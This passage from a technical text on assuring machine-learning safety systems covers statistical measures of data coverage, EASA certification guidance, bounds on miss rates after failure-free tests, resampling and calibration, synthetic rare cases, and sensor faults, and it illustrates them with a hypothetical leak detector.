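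They first tried the chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether data could have come from a given distribution. The dataset was so large that the test rejected every parameter, including time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. Suppose a target puts half of the records in each of two bins and the actual split is 50.2 to 49.8. With 1,000 records, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual rejection threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million records, it is 31.5. The test correctly detects a difference, but the difference is too small to matter. V is 0.004 in both cases because it divides χ² by the number of records.

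The test also assumes independent records, and rows from the same encounter are no more independent than segments from the same bearing.

With the chi-squared test ruled out, Stefani and colleagues reported the other measures for each parameter:

| System and parameter | Target | Range used | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
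| Vertical: own climb or descent rate | Normal | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 173.95% | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: bearing of other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
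| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 100% | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 469.36% | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 272.62% | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Data can fill most of the bins and still match the target distribution poorly, as with relative altitude, the height difference between the two aircraft. The records span nearly the whole range from −2,800 to 2,800 feet, but most are within 500 feet of zero, while the target is spread much more widely. Most of the divergence comes from height differences of a few hundred to about 2,000 feet, where there are far fewer records than the target requires.

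### Why the two scores disagree

Cramér's V nevertheless rates relative altitude as good. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the KL divergence, which is very sensitive to empty bins. They trust either score only if every bin contains at least one record. Four of the eight parameters meet this requirement, but relative altitude does not, so the disagreement doesn't affect its result.

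Empty bins cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the published formulas cannot give both scores for the same bins. An empty bin adds its full target share to V². For relative altitude, V² is only 0.028, so empty bins could hold at most 2.8 per cent of the target. Stefani and colleagues gave empty bins a share of one in a million, so the divergence would have to be below about 0.4 in natural logarithms, even allowing for nearly empty bins, but they report 1.0382.

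A likely explanation is an extra division in the calculation of V. Stefani and colleagues say that V adjusts for the degrees of freedom (one less than the number of bins) as well as the number of records, but their formula for this comparison adjusts only for the records. With 100 bins, the extra adjustment would make V about ten times smaller. Reversing it gives relative altitude a V of about 1.67, which is a clear fail and is consistent with data bunched so tightly around zero. The scores for distance to the other aircraft and for time to closest approach in the horizontal system fit this explanation well, but the scores for the other aircraft's speed do not. Until someone checks the calculation, the V ratings are weak evidence that any of these parameters is well represented.

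Even a correct score would not show whether the problem was the data or the target distribution. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that relative altitude failed partly because they compared it with a broad normal distribution, whereas height differences in real encounters are mostly small. They recommend replacing the assumed targets with distributions from operational surveillance data. Failure against an assumed target is therefore a reason to check both the data and the assumption before collecting more records.

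The simulations were designed for another purpose, which affected the domain as well as the data. Only one aircraft manoeuvred in the earlier vertical experiments, so Stefani and colleagues set the other aircraft's vertical rate to zero in the domain. They also fixed the first aircraft's speed at a single value in the horizontal domain. These simplifications are reasonable for demonstrating the method, which was the aim. However, encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends do not count as missing because the domain excludes them, even though the vertical network takes that aircraft's vertical rate as an input. A team assessing a real product would have to keep such conditions in the domain and report the gap.

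### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The method follows guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them, which it calls anticipated means of compliance. As Stefani and colleagues summarise them, these parts bear most directly on coverage:

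| Item | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Objective DA-04 | The company states its requirements for the quality of the training, validation and test data, including their completeness, representativeness and origin |
| Anticipated means of compliance DM-07-2 | The company checks that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the operating domain, for example with a chi-squared test |
| Objective DM-08 | The company confirms that the test data cover the whole operating domain with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
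| Objective LM-16 | The company considers pairwise coverage of the domain's parameters |

This guidance sets no numerical threshold for representativeness, so a company has to propose one and defend it. The chi-squared test is one of the suggested methods, but it is nearly useless as a pass-fail criterion for data sets as large as the German one.

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into small boxes, with one dimension per parameter, and counting the records in each box. This works when there are few parameters. With the bins used in the German study, the horizontal system's five varying parameters make 2 billion boxes (100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 20). Even if every row landed in a different box, 1.97 million rows would fill less than 0.1 per cent of them. Taking the parameters two at a time gives 68,000 combinations of bins, which is a more realistic target and helps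 to explain the interest in pairwise coverage. Stefani and colleagues leave that check to separate work, so their results cover only individual parameters.

EASA also suggests plotting a data set in two or three dimensions to look for clusters and empty areas. It says teams must assess completeness case by case, mostly through extensive work by experts. Experts should also check that the list of operating parameters is itself correct and complete.

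EASA's rulemaking has not replaced the concept paper. Issue 02 dates from March 2024, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for a conference of aviation regulators (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to the comments by 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* for the news site AVweb. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

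EASA released a draft of the concept paper's next version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to systems that may operate with no human present. The objectives in the table come from Issue 02, and their wording or numbering could change before they become rules.

### Labelling driving scenes so that they can be counted

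Aircraft simulations record altitude and speed automatically, but driving videos do not come with labels for events such as another vehicle turning across the car's path. Someone has to watch the videos and add those labels before anyone can measure coverage. According to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), this takes a person 10 to 15 minutes per scene. At that rate, labelling 90,000 scenes would take at least 15,000 hours.

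Yildiz and colleagues, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, developed a model to do this. They took their categories from a large American study of ordinary driving, which lists 95 kinds of conflict between road users or with the road's surroundings. They used the 68 that involve other traffic, such as a rear-end conflict or a vehicle turning into another's path. Their data were 90,000 scenes from Nuro's vehicles, each 5 to 15 seconds long.

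An annotation system labelled 10,000 randomly chosen scenes. Yildiz and colleagues used 8,000 of these to adapt a large model that interprets images and text, and kept 2,000 for testing. The adapted model labelled the other 80,000 scenes. The researchers then used these labels to develop SCOUT, a much smaller model that takes as input the information a self-driving vehicle has already extracted from its sensors.

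They compared the models by macro-averaged F1. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the real conflicts and raises few false alarms, and macro-averaging gives each category equal weight. On the 2,000 test scenes, the large model scored 0.84 and took 69.4 seconds per scene, while SCOUT scored 0.80 and took 7.3 seconds. A simple classifier took 2.4 seconds but scored only 0.58.

These scores measure agreement with the annotation system, whose labels may be wrong. Yildiz and colleagues call the labels human, but they describe the system as mostly automated and built on rules that experts designed. If those rules missed a certain kind of near-collision, a model that made the same mistake would score higher than one that detected it.

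The errors matter most for rare conflicts, which are also the most likely gaps. Suppose 10 of the 90,000 scenes contain a certain conflict, and a model finds all 10 but also wrongly reports the conflict in 0.1 per cent of the other scenes. The team would count about 100 examples, of which about 90 would be mistakes. If there were no real examples, the same false-alarm rate would make an absent condition look well covered. Yildiz and colleagues report average scores for broad groups of conflicts, so readers cannot tell how often this happens for the rarest kinds. SCOUT is a reasonable way to search a large collection for candidates, but someone should watch the scenes it finds before the team counts a rare condition as covered.

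### What the counts would find in the leak detector's data

The plant's leak detector has one gap of each kind, and the measures work differently on each. Its 10,000 test windows could span the full range of pressures and fill every pressure bin without including any data from a drifted sensor. If the team adds sensor condition to its list, with the values "normal", "slight drift" and "severe drift", two of the three bins are empty, which makes the gap obvious. Counting filled bins reveals this gap once someone has thought to ask about drift and can tell which sensors have drifted.

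Leaks are harder to judge because the data can match the target share even when they contain too few separate leaks. If the plant leaks for 0.4 per cent of its operating time, the 40 leak windows match the target exactly, and the KL divergence and Cramér's V are both 0. The team would find the shortage only by counting separate leaks. It could set a higher target share for leaks, but it could then meet that target by cutting the same 5 leaks into more windows.

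The 200 windows that the engineers disagree about would fill a bin for rapid load changes, and the count would not show the disagreement. Pairwise coverage could also depend on which engineer's labels the team used. If one engineer marked some of these windows as leaks and the other marked none, the pair "leak during a load change" would be present in one version of the data and missing from the other. The team would have to compare the two sets of labels to find the disagreement and investigate the plant to settle it.

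## Rare events and what a few examples can show

Suppose the leak detector catches all 5 leaks in its test set and marks all 40 of their windows correctly. Its measured miss rate is zero, but its true rate could be much higher. A detector that misses one leak in ten would still catch 5 in a row 59 per cent of the time. A test with no misses therefore rules out only miss rates above a level that depends on how many independent leaks the test contains.

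### The bound after a clean test

Let p be the true miss rate, the probability that the detector misses a leak. It catches each leak with probability 1 − p. If the result on one leak has no bearing on the others, the probability of catching all n leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

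p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the 40 windows were independent, the bound on the detector's miss rate would be 7.2 per cent. Five independent leaks give a bound of 45 per cent. If the true miss rate were above the bound, a test with no misses would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the miss rate is below the bound also depends on what the engineers knew about the detector before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

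| Independent leaks in a clean test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of failure-free trials needed to claim failure rates below 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate takes about ten times as many trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shortcut for surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n cases. When n is over 30, the upper bound on the complication's rate is about 3/n. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

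A team whose detector catches 298 of 299 leaks can no longer claim a miss rate below 1 per cent. To support that claim, the team would need to test the detector on 473 leaks in total, with no further misses. The developers would probably retrain the detector after a miss, and the count for the new version would start again from zero.

Nuclear engineers have used this kind of test on conventional software. They put the final version of the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence. The formula requires about 4,600 demands without a failure to support that claim.

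The formula assumes that the results are independent and that the test leaks are a fair sample of the leaks the plant will have. A test on 299 slow leaks from one type of joint gives no bound for burst pipes. The labels must also be correct, and the team must not have used the test leaks to choose or adjust the detector.

Before running the test, the team should decide what miss rate it can tolerate. Under *R-BED*, a claim stays unresolved if the upper bound on the miss rate is above that limit. For example, the claim that a detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of leaks is unresolved if the detector has caught 5 leaks out of 5. The test gives no evidence against the claim, but five leaks are far too few to support it.

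### Forty windows or five leaks

The true value of the 40 windows lies somewhere between 5 and 40 independent leaks. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains how to estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as a set of related ones:

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the average number from each source, and ρ is the correlation between examples from the same source. If 600 segments include 20 from each source and the correlation is 0.6, they provide about as much information as 48 independent segments.

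The leak windows come in groups of 8 on average. With the same correlation, they would be equivalent to 7.7 independent leaks, and the bound on the miss rate would be about 32 per cent. But the team cannot estimate the correlation between misses from a test with no misses. Counting leaks is safer, and *Model validation in machine learning* likewise recommends using the number of separate sources, because the correlation is rarely known precisely.

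Overlapping windows inflate the count further. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) compared two classifiers on motion recordings from 51 people in one data set and 22 in another. Overlapping each window with the next by 75 per cent produced almost four times as many test windows as using no overlap, but less than doubled the information about which classifier was more accurate.

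Shi and colleagues also simulated pairs of classifiers with equal accuracy. A sound statistical test should wrongly report a difference between them about 5 per cent of the time. When the windows overlapped by 75 per cent, a test that treated them as independent had an error rate of 16.9 per cent for claims about the recordings already collected. For claims about new people, its error rate reached 72.4 per cent. Using one result per person reduced that to 5.5 per cent.

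A team should therefore choose what to count based on what it wants to claim. If it wants to claim that the leak detector will work at other plants, it should count plants, so it has one example, however many leaks it records at its own plant.

Even at a single plant, recording enough leaks takes a long time. The 10,000 one-minute windows cover about a week. At 5 leaks a week, the team would need almost 14 months to record 299 leaks, and the team could not use any of them for training.

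### Data that match operation contain few faults

A team that cannot wait that long may change the mix of its data instead. Adelard describes the trade-off in its report for the UK's nuclear regulator. If the data have the same distribution as in operation, the team can be more confident that a model which passes its tests will meet its requirements in use. But such data contain few unusual events, so the model may perform worse when one happens.

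Having few examples of rare events is a serious problem for a safety system. Adelard notes that operators often rely most on the safety function during plant faults and sensor failures, yet these make up a very small part of real data. Over-representing hazardous cases, as Adelard suggests for leaks, adds examples of faults, but the data then no longer reflect how often faults occur in operation.

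Adelard's advice on test data is not entirely consistent. Adelard accepts in one place that test data may have a different mix from training data, but elsewhere advises developers who split a single data set to keep both parts similar and to make the test part representative of operation. If a team has added extra leaks to its training data, the test part cannot be both similar to the training part and representative of operation.

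The team can largely avoid this conflict by choosing the training and test mixes separately. The training mix only has to produce a good detector. For testing, the team needs many leaks to estimate the miss rate, and it needs the mix found in operation to work out how many alarms will be genuine.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of leak windows and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal ones. If leaks are added to the test until half of its windows show them, 99 per cent of the detector's alarms are genuine. That falls to 28 per cent in a plant where 0.4 per cent of windows show leaks. The team can calculate the plant figure from the test results by weighting leak and normal windows by how often each occurs in the plant. To do this, it needs to know how often leaks happen there, and the added leaks must resemble those the plant will have.

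### What oversampling does to predicted probabilities

Many models output a probability, and the system raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. Oversampling, which repeats rare examples in the training data, and undersampling, which discards common ones, both make the probabilities for the rare class too high.

The odds of a leak are the probability of a leak divided by the probability of no leak. A model's estimate of these odds depends on both the window and how common leaks are in its training data. In operation, there is one leak window for every 249 normal ones. If the team trains on equal numbers of each, the model's odds will be about 249 times too high.

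Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, sets out a standard correction:

p_corr = p r / (p r + (1 − p) s)

Here p is the model's output, r is the share of leaks in operation divided by their share in training (0.004/0.5 = 0.008), and s is the same ratio for normal windows (0.996/0.5 = 1.992). The correction reduces an output of 90 per cent to 3.5 per cent and one of 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

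The correction assumes that leaks in the training data look the same as leaks in operation but are more common. A popular method called SMOTE breaks this assumption because it creates new examples by interpolating between similar rare ones. Liu tried SMOTE on five public data sets and measured the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. With one type of model, the gap was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after.

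Recalibration worked much better and reduced the gap to 0.026. It uses held-out examples to learn how often the event happens at each level of output. The team therefore needs real leaks in its held-out data, and 5 would be too few to fit a reliable curve. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of SMOTE, describes simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the probabilities.

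The worst result in Liu's study came from undersampling a data set with only 34 rare examples among 2,417, which raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this rise to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples, because another sample of the same size did equally badly. But both samples were balanced, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of size from that of the changed mix. A model trained on balanced data that could not tell the classes apart would give every case a probability of about 50 per cent, although only 1.4 per cent of cases are rare. The changed mix alone could therefore explain a gap this large.

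Resampling often fails to bring the better detection that might justify less accurate probabilities. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, first with the original mix of patients and then with equal numbers with and without the outcome. They left the test data unchanged. On average, resampling made the models' probabilities less accurate and left their ability to rank patients by risk the same or slightly worse.

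Undersampling raised the mean squared error of one model for undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4 per cent of the people in the data, from 0.027 to 0.184 without improving its ranking. The main exception, where ranking did improve, was a model that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Its ranking score rose from 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but its squared error also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118.

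*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a study of logistic regression, found that moving the alarm threshold balanced missed cases and false alarms about as well as resampling did. If missing a leak is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the plant should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a leak is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, which is another reason not to distort them in training.

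Most of this evidence comes from tables of patient records and similar data. Andersen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to extremely small data sets with very rare outcomes, and the leak data fit that description. Oversampling may still help a neural network that processes pressure signals, but the team should check the network's probabilities afterwards.

A team that oversamples should first split its data into training and test sets. Otherwise, copies of rare examples from the test set, or new examples interpolated from them, can end up in the training set. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrates this with random data, which no model can predict. Models trained after a correct split did no better than chance, but models appeared to do much better when the oversampling method SMOTE was applied to the whole data set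 before the split.

### Experiments with synthetic rare cases

Repeating or blending recordings of 5 leaks adds very little information about other leaks. A simulator or generative model could add examples of leaks that differ from those 5 if it draws on information that isn't in the recordings.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) compares a language model trained on real case reports, on synthetic reports, and on both. Adding synthetic reports to the real ones raised diagnostic accuracy by 7.31 percentage points for the diseases with the least real data. Real reports covered only 3.5 per cent of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and synthetic reports raised coverage to 32.84 per cent.

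The model trained on synthetic reports alone was right 39.08 per cent of the time, compared with 37.58 per cent for the model trained on real ones. The synthetic reports used the known signs and symptoms of each disease, which probably explains much of their value. Doctors can have a useful description of a disease even when there are hardly any published cases.

Real examples of machine faults can still matter when simulated ones are available. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines real bearing faults with faults from a digital twin, a computer model of the machine. The classifier's accuracy was 81.7 per cent when the real-data ratio for the faults was 10 per cent, and 90.7 per cent when the ratio was 70 per cent.

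The average does not show how often the classifier labelled faulty samples as normal, which is the most dangerous error. At the 10 per cent ratio, it recognised 92.3 per cent of normal samples but only 69.0 per cent of faults in the bearing's balls and 72.8 per cent of those in its inner ring. Only 65.3 per cent of the samples it classified as normal were normal, so a maintenance team relying on it would have left many faulty bearings in service. The comparison shows the value of adding real faults but does not isolate the contribution of the simulated ones.

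Synthetic examples can also make a model worse at recognising the condition they are meant to cover. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) added generated images and labels to the training data of a land-use mapping model, and the model became worse at finding rivers, which were a rare class.

The researchers traced part of this failure to the amount of river in each image. Real images with a river contained about 2.7 times as much river as generated ones. The training procedure made the problem worse because it used the real data to calculate how often to show rivers, then drew images from a pool with too many of the generated river scenes. A standard measure of realism did not reveal the problem, as the generated images had scored respectably on it. The experiment kept the total amount of training fixed, so synthetic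 examples took the place of real ones. Synthetic examples might do less harm if the team could train on both in full.

Developers should check each rare condition separately, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some conditions falls. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) reports higher average accuracy after adding generated faces of people with rare diseases, but the model became worse at recognising some of the diseases. The researchers also used the same images to choose the best version of the model and to report its accuracy, so the reported gains may be overstated.

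Generated images can also be compared with simple alterations of real images, which take far fewer resources to make. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested several kinds of generated images on a medical triage task and a robotic welding data set. The generated images did not consistently improve a classifier more than AugMix, a method that mixes simple alterations of existing images. Those that were correct and closely matched the real data tended to be easier to classify than real images, and mostly covered cases the classifier could already handle.

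### Why a synthetic test is only as good as its model

The same weakness is more serious in a test set. If generated cases are too easy, the test score will be too high, and adding more of them will only make the wrong score look more precise.

Suppose engineers simulate leaks as a steady fall in pressure while the plant runs at constant load. Real leaks may also start during a load change, when the pressure is already moving. A detector could catch every simulated leak and still miss most leaks that start this way, because the test contains only the kind of leak the engineers simulated. Adelard points out that even the most detailed simulations simplify or approximate. It accepts simulated data as a supplement to other sources, but considers it hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulations.

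The formula for a clean test makes the limit clear. If the detector catches 299 independent simulated leaks out of 299, the 1 per cent bound applies only to the kinds of leak that the simulator produces. Let u be the share of real leaks that are unlike any of them. The detector might miss all of these, so the bound for real leaks is:

0.01 × (1 − u) + u

If u is 10 per cent, the bound is 10.9 per cent, even if the simulator represents all other leaks perfectly. The team can estimate u only from real leaks. If all 5 of its recorded leaks resemble simulated ones, the 95 per cent upper bound on u is 45 per cent, the same as the bound on the miss rate after catching 5 leaks out of 5.

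Simulated tests are more useful for finding failures than for showing that a detector works. If the detector misses a simulated leak, engineers can check whether such a leak could happen at the plant. If it could, that one miss is enough to expose a weakness. When the detector passes, the engineers still need evidence that the simulated leaks resemble real ones.

### Too few long tasks for general-purpose AI

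Evaluators of general-purpose AI face a similar shortage when a model can do nearly everything in their test. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured in human working time, and fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would drop to half. In May it published an estimate of "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, the news site The Decoder reported. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so METR had little evidence for the estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the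 current tasks.

METR runs each task six times, which gives 30 runs for 5 long tasks. These provide less evidence than runs of 30 different long tasks would, because runs of the same task often have the same result. When METR tested GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third.

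METR can write new tasks instead of waiting for them to occur, but it usually has to pay skilled people to complete each one to find out how long it takes. A 16-hour task takes each person at least two working days. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Version 1.1 was still the current suite in early September 2026.

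## Degraded sensors and replaced equipment

Recordings of 299 leaks would be of limited use to the plant if they all came from healthy sensors, because the same leak produces different numbers on a healthy sensor, on one that has begun to read high, and on its replacement.

### What each fault does to a reading

For a sensor that produces a single number, one equation describes most faults:

r(t) = g x(t) + b(t) + e(t)

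Here x(t) is the true pressure at time t and r(t) is the reading. The gain g is how much the reading rises when the pressure rises by one unit, b(t) is an offset, and e(t) is random noise. In a sensor that works properly, g is 1, b is 0 and e is small.

Bias is a constant offset. If a technician sets a gauge to zero while the pipe still holds some pressure, every later reading will be too low. With sensor drift, the offset or the gain changes gradually. A sensor whose offset grows by 0.02 bar a month will be 0.24 bar out after a year, although the change from one day to the next is too small to notice. Added noise, perhaps from a loose connector, leaves the average correct but scatters the individual readings.

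To see what these faults do to a model, suppose the leak detector uses only one pressure sensor. Readings average 6.0 bar in normal operation and 5.6 bar during a leak, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar in both cases. Leaks make up 0.4 per cent of windows, and the plant considers a missed leak 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The detector should then raise an alarm whenever the reading is below 5.78 bar. If the readings follow normal distributions, its error rates are:

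| State of the sensor | Leak windows missed | Normal windows with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Reads 0.1 bar high | 22% | 0.06% |
| Reads 0.2 bar high | 59% | 0.001% |
| Reads 0.1 bar low | 0.3% | 11% |
| Twice the usual scatter | 19% | 13% |

Operators soon notice a sensor that reads low because it causes so many false alarms, but one that reads high reduces the number of alarms. When a sensor reads 0.1 bar high, false alarms fall from about 19 a day to about one, which operators may well mistake for an improvement, but the detector also misses almost six times as many leak windows as before.

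Dropout means that no reading arrives. The model still needs a number, so other software has to supply one. A zero looks like a burst pipe, while repeating the last good reading shows a steady 6.0 bar throughout a leak that starts a minute after the dropout begins.

Dirt often affects only part of the input. A drop of water on a lens blurs only one patch of every image. Sludge in the narrow pipe that leads to a pressure sensor can make the sensor register a fall in pressure later and more gradually, so a sudden leak resembles an ordinary change in load.

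A misaligned sensor may measure accurately but in the wrong direction. In the stop-sign example, the detector must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. If someone knocks the camera one degree to the side, a sign 80 metres away appears about 1.4 metres from its true position (80 × tan 1°). The detector could draw a perfect box around the sign in the image and still fail the requirement.

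### Why the wrong answer can look certain

The single-sensor detector also shows how a model can be confident and wrong. With the figures above, the logarithm of the odds of a leak is a straight line:

log odds = log(0.004/0.996) − 40(r − 5.8) = −5.5 − 40(r − 5.8)

The first term reflects how rare leaks are. The slope of 40 is the 0.4 bar gap between the two averages divided by the square of the standard deviation. At a typical leak reading of 5.6 bar, the formula gives a 92 per cent probability of a leak. If the sensor reads 0.4 bar high, the same leak produces a reading of 6.0 bar, and the probability falls to about 1 in 740,000. The formula is correct for a sensor that works properly, but has no term for the sensor's condition.

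If the sensor reads a full bar low while the plant is running normally, it shows 5.0 bar. That is six standard deviations below the average leak reading, so the training data almost certainly contain nothing like it. The detector nevertheless gives a leak probability above 99.9999999 per cent, because the line continues at the same slope beyond the data. Neural networks have more complicated shapes, but training on clean examples does not directly teach them to become less certain when a sensor fails. A detector that can only choose between "leak" and "no leak" also cannot report a broken sensor.

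Checking the probabilities on held-out data doesn't help if the same healthy sensor recorded it. A second sensor on the pipe could reveal the fault because the two readings would disagree. But if the two always agreed during training, the model may rely on one of them, or average them, which would only halve the error. To learn what a disagreement means, the model needs examples in which one instrument is wrong, such as the faulty altimeter that Banks and Ashmore wanted in the data for their landing detector.

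### Faults that practitioners found only in use

Teams were having trouble with hardware well before the current generation of models. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020 for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. They worked on applications such as cancer detection, road safety and landslide detection. The researchers were looking for what they called data cascades, in which a problem with data causes a series of later problems, and they report that 92 per cent of the practitioners had experienced at least one.

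The most common type, described by 29 of the practitioners (54.7 per cent), arose when a system interacted with the physical world. That figure includes changes in the environment and in people's behaviour as well as sensor faults, and it measures how many practitioners reported a problem, not how often systems failed. But three-quarters of the practitioners used hardware to capture data, and their examples cover most of the faults described above.

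Practitioners working on road safety in India said that even slight camera movement, for instance from the weather, could stop a system from detecting traffic violations. A practitioner working on water consumption had to dig into the ground and cut into pipes to install sensors, which made later drift hard to detect. Another, in healthcare, described errors that got through when eye-disease equipment was not serviced every 12 months. A drop of oil or water could blur a medical image enough for a model to mistake the blur for cancer.

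Dropout can also carry information. One researcher recalled a medication-tracking system for older adults that stopped receiving data from a user, who turned out to have died. The same researcher worried that a break in the data from someone with a mental health condition might mean the person was getting worse. Software that filled the break with the person's usual values would hide this possible sign of decline instead of reporting it.

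These problems could take two or three years to appear and nearly always did so after deployment. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, one trigger appeared to be that teams trained models on clean data but used them on messy data. Teams often recorded in controlled surroundings or gave collectors strict instructions, because clean data produced good model performance. In the eye-disease case, models trained on clean images failed when specks of dust appeared on new ones. A few practitioners watched their data sources for changes and retrained their models. In rare cases, they added noisy images to the training data. Adding noise makes sense if it resembles what the equipment will produce, but random speckle would not prepare a model for a camera that has turned on its mount.

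### When the new part works perfectly

Replacement equipment can cause the same errors even when nothing is faulty. Suppose the plant's new pump runs at 6.2 bar instead of 6.0. If readings during leaks rise by the same amount, the detector will miss 59 per cent of leak windows, as it would with a sensor that reads 0.2 bar high. Recalibrating the sensor will not help because the sensor is accurate. The detector needs a new threshold or data from the new pump.

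Moving a sensor can be just as disruptive. If a technician remounts a pressure sensor two metres higher on a pipe full of water, perhaps to make it easier to reach, its reading will fall by about 0.2 bar. That drop would cause false alarms in 41 per cent of normal windows.

An update to firmware, the software inside a device, can change a model's input even if the hardware stays the same. For example, an update might make a sensor report the average of its last five readings to reduce noise. If the noise in each reading is independent, this cuts its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.045 bar, but it also turns a sudden fall of 0.4 bar into five steps of 0.08 bar. A model that learned to recognise leaks by a sharp drop between two readings may then fail to detect one.

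A new camera may differ from the old one in colour, exposure or sharpening, and medical scanners from different makers can produce images of the same tissue with different brightness and texture. Sambasivan and colleagues also heard of problems when teams combined medical data from places with different scanning procedures. Such differences are particularly harmful when a model has learned to use them as clues. For example, a hospital might have two scanners, each of which has imaged 1,000 patients. One is in a specialist clinic, where 600 of the patients have a disease, and the other is in a general ward, where only 100 have it. A model could reach 75 per cent accuracy by identifying the scanner and labelling all clinic patients as ill and all ward patients as healthy. If the hospital then replaced the ward's scanner with the type used in the clinic, the model would label everyone as ill,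 and its accuracy would fall to 35 per cent.

Testing the model on a scanner that was not in its training data could expose this shortcut, but a random split would not, as with the features that identified individual bearings.

### Is the stop-sign camera "comparable"?

The stop-sign example in AMLAS involves this kind of equipment change, because the images came from a camera other than the vehicle's own. Paterson and colleagues suggest the team could argue that the two cameras have "comparable" performance characteristics and produce images of identical resolution.

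Resolution is easy to check, but two cameras with the same resolution can record the same sign at different sizes, because the number of pixels it fills also depends on the lens. For example, if both cameras produce images 1,920 pixels wide, a sign 75 centimetres wide in the middle of the view and 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide with a lens that covers 60 degrees, but about 5 pixels wide with one that covers 120 degrees. A detector trained on images from the 60-degree camera might never have had to read a sign so small at that distance.

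"Comparable" doesn't specify which characteristics the team compared or how large a difference it would accept. Besides the field of view, the comparison should cover colour, focus, noise in low light, the handling of glare, and the height and angle of the mounting. Frame rate matters because the requirement for missed signs is a percentage of frames. Processing before the detector also matters, because settings that suit one camera can remove detail from another's images. In the example, software may even out the light, remove sensor noise and resize each frame.

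The example may involve a third camera. Paterson and colleagues propose to start training from a neural network that an autonomous truck once used, because they consider the driving scenes similar. A truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's. This difference is less worrying than the one in the training images, since further training can correct a poor starting point, but only if it uses images that resemble what the car's camera will record.

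Specifications and measurements on test charts would be reasonable first evidence. Stronger evidence would come from mounting both cameras on one car and driving past the same signs. The team would run the unchanged detector on both recordings and count signs, not frames, because frames of one sign are not independent. An invented trial of 400 signs might end like this:

| | New camera finds the sign | New camera misses it |
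|---|---|---|
| Old camera finds the sign | 380 | 11 |
| Old camera misses it | 5 | 4 |

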